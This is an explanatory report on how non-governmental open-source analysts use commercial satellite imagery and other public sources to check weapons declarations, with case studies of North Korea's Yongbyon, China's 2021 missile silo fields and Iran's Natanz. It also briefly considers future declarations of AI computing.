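# Non-governmental open-source analysts as checkers of weapons and AI computing declarations

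## What a declaration is and how outsiders came to check one

Open-source analysts work from material that anyone can obtain or buy, such as commercial satellite pictures, trade records, official documents and state television. Since the 1980s people outside government have used such material to find weapons sites and nuclear facilities that states had not disclosed. The best-known find came in 2021, when American researchers located fields of missile silos under construction in China. From here on, "outside analyst" means someone who does this work, is not a government employee and publishes the results.

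Open-source analysts' work bears on arms control because arms control depends on declarations. A state that accepts a limit on its weapons or nuclear material normally has to submit a declaration, which is a formal account of what it holds and where. Inspections and accusations of cheating all refer back to it. No treaty limits AI computing today. If one ever does, it will presumably also start with governments listing their data centers and chips, and somebody will have to check whether the lists are true.

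### Ten sites and an eleventh

Suppose a state declares ten sites. Inspectors can visit all ten, count what is there, take samples and compare the results with the paperwork. If one site holds less than the state claimed, they have a fair chance of noticing. These checks test correctness, which is whether the state accurately described what it declared.

Now suppose the state left an eleventh site off the list. The inspectors have no address for it and no records to audit, so they could spend a year at the other ten without learning that it exists. Checking a declaration for completeness means checking whether it omits anything that belongs on it.

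Completeness is harder to check because it is a claim about everywhere in the country outside the declared sites. Finding a single undeclared site would disprove it, but searches that find nothing cannot prove it, however many there are. An empty search is stronger evidence the more likely it was to find a hidden site if one existed. Suppose an observer initially sees a one-in-five chance that there is a hidden site. If a search that would find such a site half the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to one in nine. If the search would have found it nine times in ten, the chance falls to about one in forty.

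The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectorate for civilian nuclear material, learned the difference through hard experience. It had good methods for checking correctness. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes how inspectors compare a plant's books with physical stocktakings and look for missing material. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. For plutonium, that is 8 kg. But this accounting works only where there are books, and routine inspections, according to the IAEA's own overview, reach only the agreed points through which declared material should flow.

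Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, the agency discovered that Iraq also had undeclared uranium enrichment work, reprocessing experiments and a weapon design under way. Earlier inspections had missed all of it because the agency had no procedures for finding a program without obvious links to declared facilities. In principle, the agency could have demanded a special inspection elsewhere, but NTI notes that it lacked information specific enough to identify a location.

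The IAEA's governing board reaffirmed the agency's right to inspect undeclared locations, and in 1997 it approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access. Checking that a declaration is complete is still slow. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activity. An unfinished evaluation is not an accusation, but it shows how much more work it takes to check for undeclared activity than to check declared material.

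### Inspectors and spy satellites

During the Cold War, states looked for undeclared sites mostly through national technical means, the diplomatic name for their own satellites and other remote sensors. The first strategic arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, signed in 1972, had no on-site inspections, so each side checked the other from a distance. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment (treaty text reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

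American confidence in this arrangement rested on the kind of reasoning described above. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* recounts that a 1968 intelligence report flatly stated that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. The analysts could write that because they believed the CORONA satellites, which photographed huge areas of Soviet territory, would have caught any new complex. The people who ran the satellites were less sure, and by 1970 one officer thought a colleague needed to "temper the optimism" of the treaty negotiators about what the systems could do.

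The satellites were also secret, so a government that spotted a violation could not easily show anyone the proof. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed a separate, open satellite system that would be used only to verify a treaty. One argument for it was that open pictures would give the United States a basis for raising violations it had first noticed through secret sources. The government turned him down. Paine wanted the means to make a challenge, which in this report means a claim that a declaration is wrong or incomplete, backed by evidence that others can check.

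In May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its initial declaration, which included a small quantity of plutonium that it said it had separated in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and the analyses indicated several campaigns. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch implied that there was both plutonium and waste that North Korea had not declared. The samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

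So the agency looked for waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium because separating one kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic meters of it. Satellite pictures showed two possible sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. One was a building that two IAEA officials had already visited, where their hosts had told them it had a single storey. Pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. The other site had the layout of a waste store. Later pictures showed workers covering the ground there with earth, and then trees and shrubs in place and the road gone.

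Blix attributed the information to "a third party", which a United Nations account identifies as the United States. The IAEA's board saw the pictures in closed session. According to a former inspector's recollections, published by the American national laboratory PNNL, they were enough to win the board's backing for a special inspection. North Korea insisted that both sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, refused access and announced that it was leaving the treaty. On 1 April 1993 the board found it in non-compliance. The public could not examine the pictures, which came from North Korea's main enemy.

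### What a bought picture can show

Commercial imagery, the satellite pictures that private companies sell, removes the secrecy. Its usefulness depends first on resolution, the ground distance that one pixel covers. In a comparison by EOS Data Analytics, a vendor, a port is a fuzzy shape at 10 m, while at 30 cm a viewer can count the ships. SkyFi, which resells images, says that buildings and vehicles are visible at 50 cm, and that at 30 cm a viewer can tell a car from a bus or see the cooling units on a roof. Simple arithmetic on the pixels roughly supports these claims, though sellers have an interest in overstating what their images show.

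| Resolution | Length of a 100 m building | Length of a 12 m truck | What an analyst can usually make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 10 pixels | about 1 pixel | Large buildings as blocks, cleared land, the outline of a port |
| 3 m | 33 pixels | 4 pixels | Building outlines, roads, the progress of excavation; trucks as smudges |
| 50 cm | 200 pixels | 24 pixels | Small buildings, individual vehicles |
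| 30 cm | 333 pixels | 40 pixels | Types of vehicle, equipment on roofs |

Heric and Luc (1996) tested this for the Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another. They simulated images at progressively finer resolutions and found that the treaty-relevant information in them rose exponentially as resolution improved from 10 m.

People have exaggerated what enhancement can add to coarse satellite pictures since such pictures first went on sale. In the Los Angeles Times' *Satellites Show a World of Secrets*, a former director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency described a demonstration of enhancement techniques for the French satellite SPOT that brought out the facial expressions of a small girl. A SPOT pixel covered 100 square meters, so the picture he described cannot have come from the satellite.

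Professional interpreters also distinguish detecting a thing from identifying it, and they recognize much of what they identify by its layout. IEEE's *Image Interpretability Rating Scale* (2022) has entries for identifying one type of Soviet air-defense site from its road pattern, and for detecting the roads and fences of missile silos "within a known ICBM complex". An analyst who already knows where the complex is can learn a lot from a mediocre picture. Checking whether a declaration is complete requires finding the complex first, and for that a broad search at modest resolution may be more useful than a sharp photograph of the wrong place. The United States divided the work this way in the 1960s, using CORONA to search and a sharper satellite, GAMBIT, to photograph selected targets.

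The other key quantity is revisit, how often a satellite system photographs the same place. A picture every few weeks will catch the construction of a silo or a building, which takes months, but may miss a truck that unloads overnight. Clouds lengthen the gaps between usable pictures, though radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, explains how analysts compare radar images from repeated passes to find disturbed ground, such as a road that heavy vehicles have used between two dates.

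A buyer can order a new picture or search a company's archive. A new picture shows a site as it is now, provided that the satellite has room in its schedule and the sky is clear. Archived pictures can show the site before anyone thought of hiding anything, which is how the buried storey at Yongbyon came to light. In practice, not everyone can buy the imagery they need. Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, points out that fresh or specialized imagery can cost more than an individual can pay, and that access may depend on personal connections and the supplier's release policy.

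### How the pictures left government hands

The first civilian satellite pictures were too coarse for much of this. The United States launched Landsat 1 in July 1972, and its early sensor had a resolution of 80 m, according to XNATMAP's *30 Years of SPOT Data*. By the mid-1980s, Landsat 5 had reached 30 m. France launched SPOT 1 in February 1986 with a resolution of 10 m. Its steerable mirrors let it look sideways and so observe a given site every five days, according to GIM International's *SPOT Programme Celebrates Three Decades in Orbit*.

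Two months after that launch, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and Soviet officials at first denied it. USGS's *EarthView Chernobyl 30 Years Later* (2016) credits Landsat 5 with the first civilian confirmation, three days after the explosion. An infrared band showed the burning graphite of the reactor core as a bright spot. The thermal band showed that the plant's whole cooling pond was at one temperature. In earlier images, warm water had flowed from the plant into the pond and cooled as it circulated, so the even temperature meant the plant was not running. Sharper pictures from SPOT followed. PBS's *Spy Photos That Made History* calls ABC News's use of these pictures the first time a news organization had independently confirmed a major story with commercial satellite imagery.

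Researchers were soon buying satellite images too. In the early 1990s, when North Korea's program was already before the IAEA, Leonard Doyle reported in The Independent that analysts at King's College London had bought images of Yongbyon for £1,500 each. They compared one from 1986 with another from 1990 and found extensive new construction at the suspected plutonium plant. The Independent presented this as prima facie evidence of a full-scale bomb program, but the images could not support that claim because they showed construction but not the chemistry inside the plant. In the same coverage, an IAEA spokesman said that even inspectors who had been inside could not verify whether the plant was making plutonium.

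Resolution stopped being the main obstacle after 1999, when the private satellite Ikonos began delivering pictures that, according to Nightingale's *From Space to Story in Data Journalism*, rivaled those of spy satellites. In 2010, by Korda's account, the best resolution that most sellers offered at an affordable price was still close to one meter; several can now provide 25 cm or better. Satellites also photographed the same places more often as companies launched more of them. By 2021 the American company Planet had more than 200 in orbit and, Good Authority reported, claimed to photograph all of the Earth's land every day. Analysts still watch Yongbyon, now publicly. In 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023), outside analysts examined one of the two places that North Korea had refused to open thirty years before.

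### Who the outside analysts are

Non-governmental open-source analysts are a varied group. University centers such as the one at King's College train students and study particular countries over years. Investigative groups such as Bellingcat developed around social media posts and geolocation, which means working out where a photograph or video was shot. More recently, AI research institutes such as Epoch AI have applied the same methods to data centers. Ashdown extends the category to people who study Google Earth alone in their bedrooms after work and post the results.

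Other projects count arsenals, chiefly the one at the Federation of American Scientists, where Korda works. In 2010 his colleagues Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris were about to publish an estimate of 5,100 warheads for the United States when the government released its own figure, 5,113, for the first time. The United States is a favorable case, though, because it publishes budgets and answers freedom-of-information requests. The method may do far worse on a state that publishes next to nothing.

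Nobody appoints these analysts, and they choose their own subjects. Ashdown finds no common standard that they must meet and no body to which they answer. An intelligence agency works in secret, but it has a chain of command and, in a democracy, some legislative oversight. Ashdown also suspects that most of these analysts check their information less strictly than governments do. Their work is more open, however, because a skeptic can often buy the same picture and examine it.

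Anyone can buy the satellite images that non-governmental analysts use to challenge a declaration, but it is much less clear whether the state they contradict will check the images or believe the analysts. *Satellites and the Changing Politics of Transparency in World Politics* (Müller 2023) studied public disclosures about China's silos and Russia's war in Ukraine. It found that the disclosures shaped debate in the United States and internationally, but that China and Russia carried on with what they were doing. Many of the analysts, and many of the companies that sell them images, are from Western countries, so other states may dismiss their findings as North Korea could dismiss the images of 1992, as the work of an enemy.

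## How the Chinese missile silo fields were found in 2021

At the start of 2021 China had about 20 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), each an underground shaft that holds one missile. Between late June and mid-August, analysts published satellite evidence that China was building or preparing more than 250 new silos in three fields in its northern deserts. Analysts outside government found two of the three fields in commercial imagery.

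### The pattern from Jilantai

The analysts knew what to look for because of a training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. The Rocket Force, the branch of the Chinese military that operates land-based missiles, had already built a few silos there, which Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists spotted in 2019. The federation's *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* follows the construction of one of them. Workers began preparing the ground in July 2019. By early August they had dug a deep hole six meters wide inside a shallower one 14 or 15 meters wide, and the next month they covered it with a shelter like a large garage. After finishing the silo, they removed the shelter and continued work on the roads and control buildings in the open. In early 2021 they put up shelters at ten more sites in the same area, this time using inflatable domes like those that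 cover indoor tennis courts.

The shelters keep out sandstorms and stop fresh concrete from freezing in winters that can go below -25°C. They also hide the details of the work from satellites, but they make the site much easier to find. Judging by the areas the federation gives, a standard dome is about 100 m long and 40 m wide. In an image with a resolution of 3 m, the dome would cover roughly 33 by 13 pixels, while the hole underneath would be two pixels across.

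### Searching the desert

Decker Eveleth had been a fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, and was about to return to the city as a student. He had worked with Jeffrey Lewis, who ran the center's East Asia program, on a list of the Rocket Force's units and bases, so he had already seen many Chinese missile sites from above. According to a Washington Post story of 30 June 2021, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News (2021), he found the silos after weeks of going through commercial satellite images of northwestern China.

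The search needed broad, frequent coverage more than the sharpest pictures. *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth's own account of the find, puts the area of a single high-resolution picture at about 30 square miles, or 78 square kilometers. Covering Gansu, the province where the first field lies, would take more than 5,000 such pictures, and few people would order them on a hunch. Planet's small Dove satellites photographed the desert almost daily at 3 m resolution, whether or not anyone had asked for it. In a press release that appeared as Sensors and Systems' *Planet’s Commercial Satellite Imagery Data Reveals Critical Geopolitical Developments* (2021), Planet claimed that nobody could have made these discoveries without the Doves. The company was about to go public and had every reason to boast, but the number of high-resolution pictures required supports its claim.

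West and southwest of the city of Yumen, Eveleth found more than a hundred of the dome shelters he knew from Jilantai, each about 3 km from its nearest neighbor. So many identical domes at regular intervals, too far from any town to be covers for tennis courts, had few likely explanations other than missile silos. The pictures also showed circular pits where crews had not yet put up a dome. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, ran from several half-buried structures to the silos, ten silos to each structure, which suggested that the structures were launch control centers.

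Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 silos under construction, while the Post reported 119. They first said that the work had started after February 2021, then went back through Planet's archive and found that it had started in March 2020 and they had overlooked it. Most of the building did come after February 2021. But images of the first shelters had been in the archive for months before any outside analyst reported them, and images of the earliest groundwork for about fifteen months. A company can photograph a place every day without anybody looking at the pictures, and a delay of that length might help a state that wanted to break a treaty quickly.

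Sharper pictures mostly came later. When Lewis and Eveleth published, they were still arranging for Planet to photograph the area daily with its higher-resolution SkySat satellites. In July the radar company Capella Space imaged one of the domes. The image showed the frame of the dome's airlock and some activity in the middle, where the hole ought to be, but little else. The best confirmation came in the autumn, after builders had removed more than 40 shelters across the sites, at least 29 of them at Yumen. Pictures of the uncovered ground from Planet and another company, Maxar, showed what appeared to be a silo hatch on a raised mound of earth, with small auxiliary buildings around it and an access road whose wide turns would suit a missile transporter. The features at Yumen closely matched those at Jilantai.

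The federation's analysts also checked for lookalikes. At some sites in China they saw similar rows of objects, much closer together, and sharper images showed that these were structures for wind turbines. Wind farms could be mistaken for silo fields in 3 m imagery because they also have identical objects at regular intervals on empty land. Even after the hatches came into view, the federation kept calling the silos "suspected" and "apparent" because China had neither confirmed nor denied what they were.

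### Hami and Hanggin Banner

Once Lewis and Eveleth had published, other people could search for the same pattern, and in less than four weeks Matt Korda found a second field near Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, 380 km northwest of Yumen. He and Kristensen announced it on 26 July in the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*. Construction had begun in March. Domes stood over at least 14 silos, and crews had cleared the soil for another 19. The figure most people remember, about 110 silos, was a projection from the grid-like outline of the whole complex, and more than two-thirds of those silos did not yet exist. The latest count, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, is 110, which matches the projection.

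The China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's Air University, made the third field public on 12 August, as *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reported at the time. The institute had found at least 29 silos under construction near Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, 13 of them under domes. People often forget that this disclosure came from US government employees rather than outside analysts. Korda himself, in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026), credits non-governmental organizations with revealing all three fields.

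| Field | Who published it, and when | First published count | Count in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | Lewis and Eveleth, 30 June 2021 | About 120 under construction | 120 |
| Hami | Federation of American Scientists, 26 July 2021 | 14 domes, 19 more sites cleared, about 110 planned | 110 |
| Hanggin Banner (also called Ordos or Yulin) | China Aerospace Studies Institute (US Air Force), 12 August 2021 | At least 29 under construction, 13 with domes | 90 |

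The silo counts have held up better than the area estimates. Outsiders can count distinct objects more reliably than they can judge where a complex ends. Lewis and Eveleth estimated that the Yumen field covered 700 square miles (about 1,800 square kilometers). A few weeks later the federation gave 800 square kilometers, and it now gives 1,110. The lower figures fit the spacing of the silos better. In a triangular grid with 3 km between neighbors, each silo takes up about 7.8 square kilometers, so 120 silos need roughly 940. The largest figure probably includes empty ground between parts of the field.

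In the autumn of 2021 the federation reported that nobody had seen other dome complexes on this scale anywhere in China. That finding covers only sites that look like the ones already found. China has also been building 30 new silos for its older liquid-fueled missile, the DF-5, in mountainous areas far from the desert fields. At Sundian, apparently one of these sites, Eveleth and another analyst had noticed tall rectangular structures rather than domes in 2020. Someone searching only for domes 3 km apart would have missed them. The federation itself warned that there might be other relevant sites nobody had spotted.

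### What the pictures left open

Analysts could tell from the pictures where China was building silos, roughly when it had started, how many it was preparing and how it had arranged them. They could not see which missile the silos were for, whether a closed silo held a missile, whether that missile carried a nuclear warhead, or why China was building them.

The estimated number of warheads depended heavily on which missile the silos would hold. Lewis and Eveleth thought the silos were probably for the DF-41, a new missile that can carry several warheads. This was a reasonable guess, since the Pentagon had reported three years in a row that China appeared to be considering silos for it. In July 2021, Korda and Kristensen put the number of warheads on Chinese ICBMs at about 185. They calculated that filling the 230 silos at Yumen and Hami with single-warhead missiles would raise the total to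 about 415, while filling them with DF-41s carrying three warheads each would raise it to more than 875.

The guess now looks wrong, at least for the silos that the Pentagon believes to be loaded. The Pentagon says they hold DF-31-class missiles, to which Kristensen and colleagues generally attribute one warhead each. At a parade in September 2025, China showed a vehicle carrying a canister labelled DF-31BJ. The "J" probably stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for a well, which the military also uses for silos. The label helped to identify the missile, which overhead pictures of Yumen could not have done. If each silo held one warhead, filling all three fields would bring the ICBM force from just over 400 warheads today to about 600.

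### Full silos or empty ones

Most of the argument in 2021 was about whether China meant to fill the silos. Lewis leaned strongly toward a shell game, in which a state builds many more silos than it has missiles and hides which ones are full. Satellites can find silos easily and accurate missiles can destroy them, so a small arsenal kept in a few silos is vulnerable. If China put 12 missiles in 120 silos, an enemy who couldn't tell which were full would have to aim at all 120. At two warheads per silo, it would use 240 warheads to destroy 12 missiles.

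The United States had planned something like this in the late 1970s for its MX missile, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles, or 23 for each missile. Lewis and Eveleth thought the layout at Yumen looked much more like that scheme than any earlier Chinese missile base. China had also used fake silos before. A 1992 history that they quote describes shallow ones, disguised to protect the early DF-5s. Eveleth nevertheless stayed neutral on whether the new silos would be empty. The two published their disagreement alongside the find, which was good practice because it let readers see that the count did not depend on the theory.

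American officials mostly took the silos as a sign of a large build-up. Cameron (2021) describes the debate in *China's Silos*. The State Department accused China of departing sharply from its long-standing strategy of minimum deterrence, which means having just enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. A department spokesperson doubted the shell game explanation because China was expanding its capacity to make fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that bombs need. Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University went further and saw a massive build-up meant to challenge the American-led international order. Tong Zhao, then at the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center in Beijing, suggested instead that Chinese leaders may have concluded that a bigger arsenal would make rivals respect China and show more restraint.

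Another view is that China is protecting its ability to strike back. This explanation doesn't require empty silos, as the shell game does. Korda and Kristensen pointed out that Yumen and Hami lie beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, unlike all of the existing DF-5 silos, and that a larger force would have a better chance of getting some warheads past American missile defenses. Both reasons could justify filling every silo. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, makes the most recent version of this case, using Chinese-language sources. He accepts that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. In his account, Chinese leaders built their earlier force against the Soviet Union, came to regard the United States as their main adversary after 2011 and decided that too little of a small force would survive an American attack.

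Cameron judged that the public evidence in August 2021 could not settle the dispute, and he quoted Lewis as saying "We just don't know." He praised James Acton, another supporter of the shell-game reading, for saying that concrete evidence of rising fissile material production would make him reconsider. Acton based his view partly on China having too little of this material to arm so many missiles.

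By that test, the shell-game explanation now looks less likely. The federation estimated that China had about 350 warheads in 2021 and now estimates about 620. Kristensen and colleagues think that the material China already had was enough for this growth and might be enough for about 1,000 warheads. They also cite reports that two large new uranium enrichment plants began operating in 2023. Zhang, who argues for the defensive reading, also considers fissile material a weaker constraint than people often assume. This evidence removes one of the better reasons for thinking that China couldn't fill every silo, though it doesn't prove that China will.

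### How many silos are loaded

In the 2024 edition of its annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, the Pentagon said that China had loaded at least some of the new silos. In the next edition, released on 23 December 2025, it said that China had "likely loaded more than 100" of the 320, or about a third. It also gave the location and layout of the three fields for the first time, according to The Washington Times (2025), more than four years after analysts had made them public in newspapers.

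The Pentagon did not publish the evidence for its figure. Korda wrote in January 2026 that his team was watching the fields regularly and had not found enough evidence in commercial imagery to corroborate the figure. He thought the Pentagon might be relying mainly on human sources or intercepted communications. By July the federation had reviewed different types of imagery from several companies, and Kristensen and colleagues reported no sign of widespread loading at any of the three fields. They added that China may have loaded missiles without a commercial satellite capturing it.

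How much this empty search should count against the Pentagon's figure depends on how likely satellites are to catch a loading. They can in principle, because a Maxar picture from the summer of 2021 appears to show one at Jilantai. If they had a one-in-five chance of catching each loading, a hundred loadings should have produced about twenty sightings, and finding nothing widespread would be very odd. If the chance was one in fifty, there should have been about two sightings, which is compatible with what the federation reported. That chance depends on how long a loading takes and whether crews do it at night or under cover. The Pentagon's figure may well be right, but for now outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

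The federation's total of about 620 warheads is not an independent check on the Pentagon's figure of more than 600. Kristensen and colleagues say they can reach the Pentagon's figure from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, which they do. They explain this openly and warn that governments and outside researchers can repeat each other's estimates until everyone seems to agree. Reports that cite the total tend to omit this caveat. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, for example, attributes the federation's total to "independent researchers".

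Many launchers are empty even by the Pentagon's estimate, which gives China 550 ICBM launchers, in silos and on trucks, and 400 missiles for them. Korda notes that the launcher figure may include some that are still under construction. Kristensen and colleagues, who count 475 launchers, think China may have assigned missiles to just over 300 of them. It is hard to tell whether China is leaving the remaining silos empty on purpose, as in a shell game, or has yet to fill them. Construction was still under way at all three fields when the federation completed its latest count, which fits the second explanation somewhat better.

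A missile in a silo may also have no warhead on it, because China is thought to keep nearly all of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. In the notes to the federation's count, Kristensen (2026) estimates that perhaps 34 warheads are on missiles of any kind, and calls that number considerably uncertain. Since early 2025 the federation has watched crews dig tunnels into a mountain at Yumen, and Hami already has two underground complexes. These could be for storing warheads, but satellites can photograph only the entrances, so analysts have to infer what is inside.

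Non-governmental analysts' pictures and government intelligence have sometimes been more useful together than apart. In April and May 2024 the federation saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, too low for anyone to load a missile underneath. The pictures alone would have supported several explanations, but a few months earlier Bloomberg had reported an American intelligence finding that corruption had left some silos with lids that didn't work properly. Repairing or replacing a lid means leaving the silo open for a long time, so the federation concluded that the covers were probably there to protect the silos during repairs.

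Analysts are still finding new construction around the fields. In May 2026, *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) used satellite images to report an extensive network of military sites nearby. China still says little about the silos themselves, but *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that the government restated in November 2025 that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires.

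### No declaration to contradict

The discovery of the silo fields is the best example of what outside analysts can do, but it is an imperfect precedent for checking declarations because China had declared nothing. China has never published the size of its arsenal or accepted a limit on it. New START, which capped American and Russian strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026, did not apply to China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does apply, but it does not explicitly forbid a recognized nuclear power from enlarging its arsenal. Korda and Kristensen argued that hundreds of new silos were hard to reconcile with China's obligation under that treaty to negotiate in good faith toward an end to the arms race. That is a fair political criticism, but the obligation sets no numerical limit that a silo count could show China had exceeded.

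So the analysts revealed the silo fields rather than challenging a Chinese declaration. They had no official list to compare with their pictures, and China had no duty to explain what the pictures showed. China also had less reason to hide the silos than a state breaking an agreement would. The builders put up large, nearly identical shelters in a regular grid on open desert, and used the same kind of shelter at a training area that foreigners were already watching. A state hiding ten extra missiles from a treaty partner would presumably take more care to conceal them.

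How well outside analysts can check a declaration also depends on what it lists. If China had declared 20 silos in 2021, the pictures of Yumen would have been very strong evidence that the declaration was incomplete. If China declared 320 silos today and said that 100 of them contained missiles, outside analysts could confirm the 320 silos but, judging by the past five years, would have great difficulty checking how many contained missiles.

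## How a published finding becomes an official question

China had no obligation to explain its silos to anyone, but a state that has accepted nuclear safeguards or joined a weapons ban does have to explain itself, though only to the other members and the inspectorate. An outside analyst's finding has official effect only if one of them takes it up. Usually another analyst or a government confirms the finding first. An official body then puts it to the state, which explains itself, opens the site or refuses. Natanz, Iran's main site for enriching uranium, went through all of these steps in 2002 and 2003, though in a different order. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope used in most power reactors and, at much higher concentrations, in bombs.

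### Natanz, 2002 and 2003

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group's account, *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), put Natanz about 100 miles north of Isfahan and Arak 150 miles south of Tehran. It was right about both places, but it described Natanz as a plant for producing nuclear fuel, which was wrong or at best vague.

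The IAEA raised the matter within weeks. At its General Conference in September, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran's vice president whether the country was building a large underground site at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak "as reported in the media", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). The vice president gave him some information and agreed to a visit in October. The visit was postponed to December, when Iran called it off, and finally took place on 21 and 22 February 2003.

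Meanwhile, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, searched for the sites. It started from the exiles' "crude geographical information" and found a picture of Natanz from 16 September 2002 in the archive of the imaging company DigitalGlobe (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003, *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*). CNN broadcast the images on 12 December. In the accompanying assessment, the institute (2002) disagreed with the exiles about the purpose of the site. Judging by the buildings and by other sources, some confidential, it thought that the site was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant and more likely to hold gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas.

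The institute's pictures cannot have prompted the IAEA's question, because ElBaradei had asked it three months earlier. They gave the public a better idea of what the site was for, and they were evidence that anyone could buy. The American government used them the next day. The Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* quotes the State Department's spokesperson as saying that Iran "clearly intended to harden and bury that facility".

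During the February visit, Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz to the agency for the first time. One was a pilot plant with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges in place. The other was a commercial plant, still under construction, for more than 50,000. Albright and Hinderstein reached about the same number for the commercial plant from the February pictures. Its two large underground halls each measured roughly 190 by 170 meters, more than 60,000 square meters in all, and the analysts allowed about one square meter per machine. They published three weeks after the visit and also drew on other sources, so the match does not show that the pictures alone were enough. Still, press reports at the time gave a figure of 5,000.

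The institute's analysts also had some success at Arak. In December 2002 they pointed out that none of Iran's reactors needed a heavy water plant, which suggested that Iran was planning one that did. They looked for such a reactor but didn't find one. In May 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to build one at Arak, starting in 2004, which explained why the search had failed.

Natanz did not clearly prove that Iran had broken its agreement with the IAEA, though people often remember it that way. Iran's arrangements with the agency followed an old standard text, which required it to supply design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. The commercial plant would not receive its first centrifuges until early 2005. The pilot plant was a less clear case, since Iran planned to start it in June 2003. The agreement did not cover heavy water plants. Since 1992 the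 agency's board had wanted states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, but Iran accepted that rule only on 26 February 2003, four days after the visit ended.

The failures that the IAEA listed that June concerned a different matter, Iran's unreported import of 1,800 kg of uranium compounds in 1991. Iran had also processed some of the material without declaring the places where it did so. The agency learned of this from the two governments involved, not from exiles or satellites. The supplier state confirmed the shipments after repeated enquiries, and Iran then acknowledged them.

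A further lead did come from open sources, which suggested that Iran had been enriching uranium at a workshop in Tehran belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but said it had never tested a centrifuge with nuclear material anywhere. The IAEA asked to visit and take samples. Iran declined, saying that it would have to allow this only under the Additional Protocol, which it had not accepted. It let inspectors into part of the workshop in March and the rest in May. The samples they took in August contained particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran conceded that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with uranium gas, including 1.9 kg that had been missing from two cylinders. Iran had earlier blamed that loss on leaking valves.

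The published claims about Natanz and Kalaye were useful mostly because they got inspectors into sites where they could take samples and compare answers. Even then, it took more than three years of investigation before the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

### Where the exiles got their information

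Outsiders may not have discovered Natanz. Jeffrey Lewis, who later published the Yumen silo finding with Eveleth, argued in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) that American intelligence already knew about the site and that someone had leaked it to the exiles. He relied mainly on a December 2002 article by the trade journalist Mark Hibbs. Western officials had told Hibbs that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year. In mid-2002, before the press conference, the United States gave the IAEA exact coordinates, and a few of the agency's staff then examined both sites in commercial images.

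American officials backed up parts of this account. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said in March 2003 that the United States had shared intelligence with the agency, and George Tenet, the former head of the CIA, said it was "flat wrong" that the exiles' reports had come as a surprise (Kerr, *Exiles and Iran Intel*). Other officials credited the opposition. President Bush told reporters that a dissident group had pointed out the sites, and John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, similarly credited opponents of the regime inside Iran. Lewis (2007) disputes Negroponte's remark in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*.

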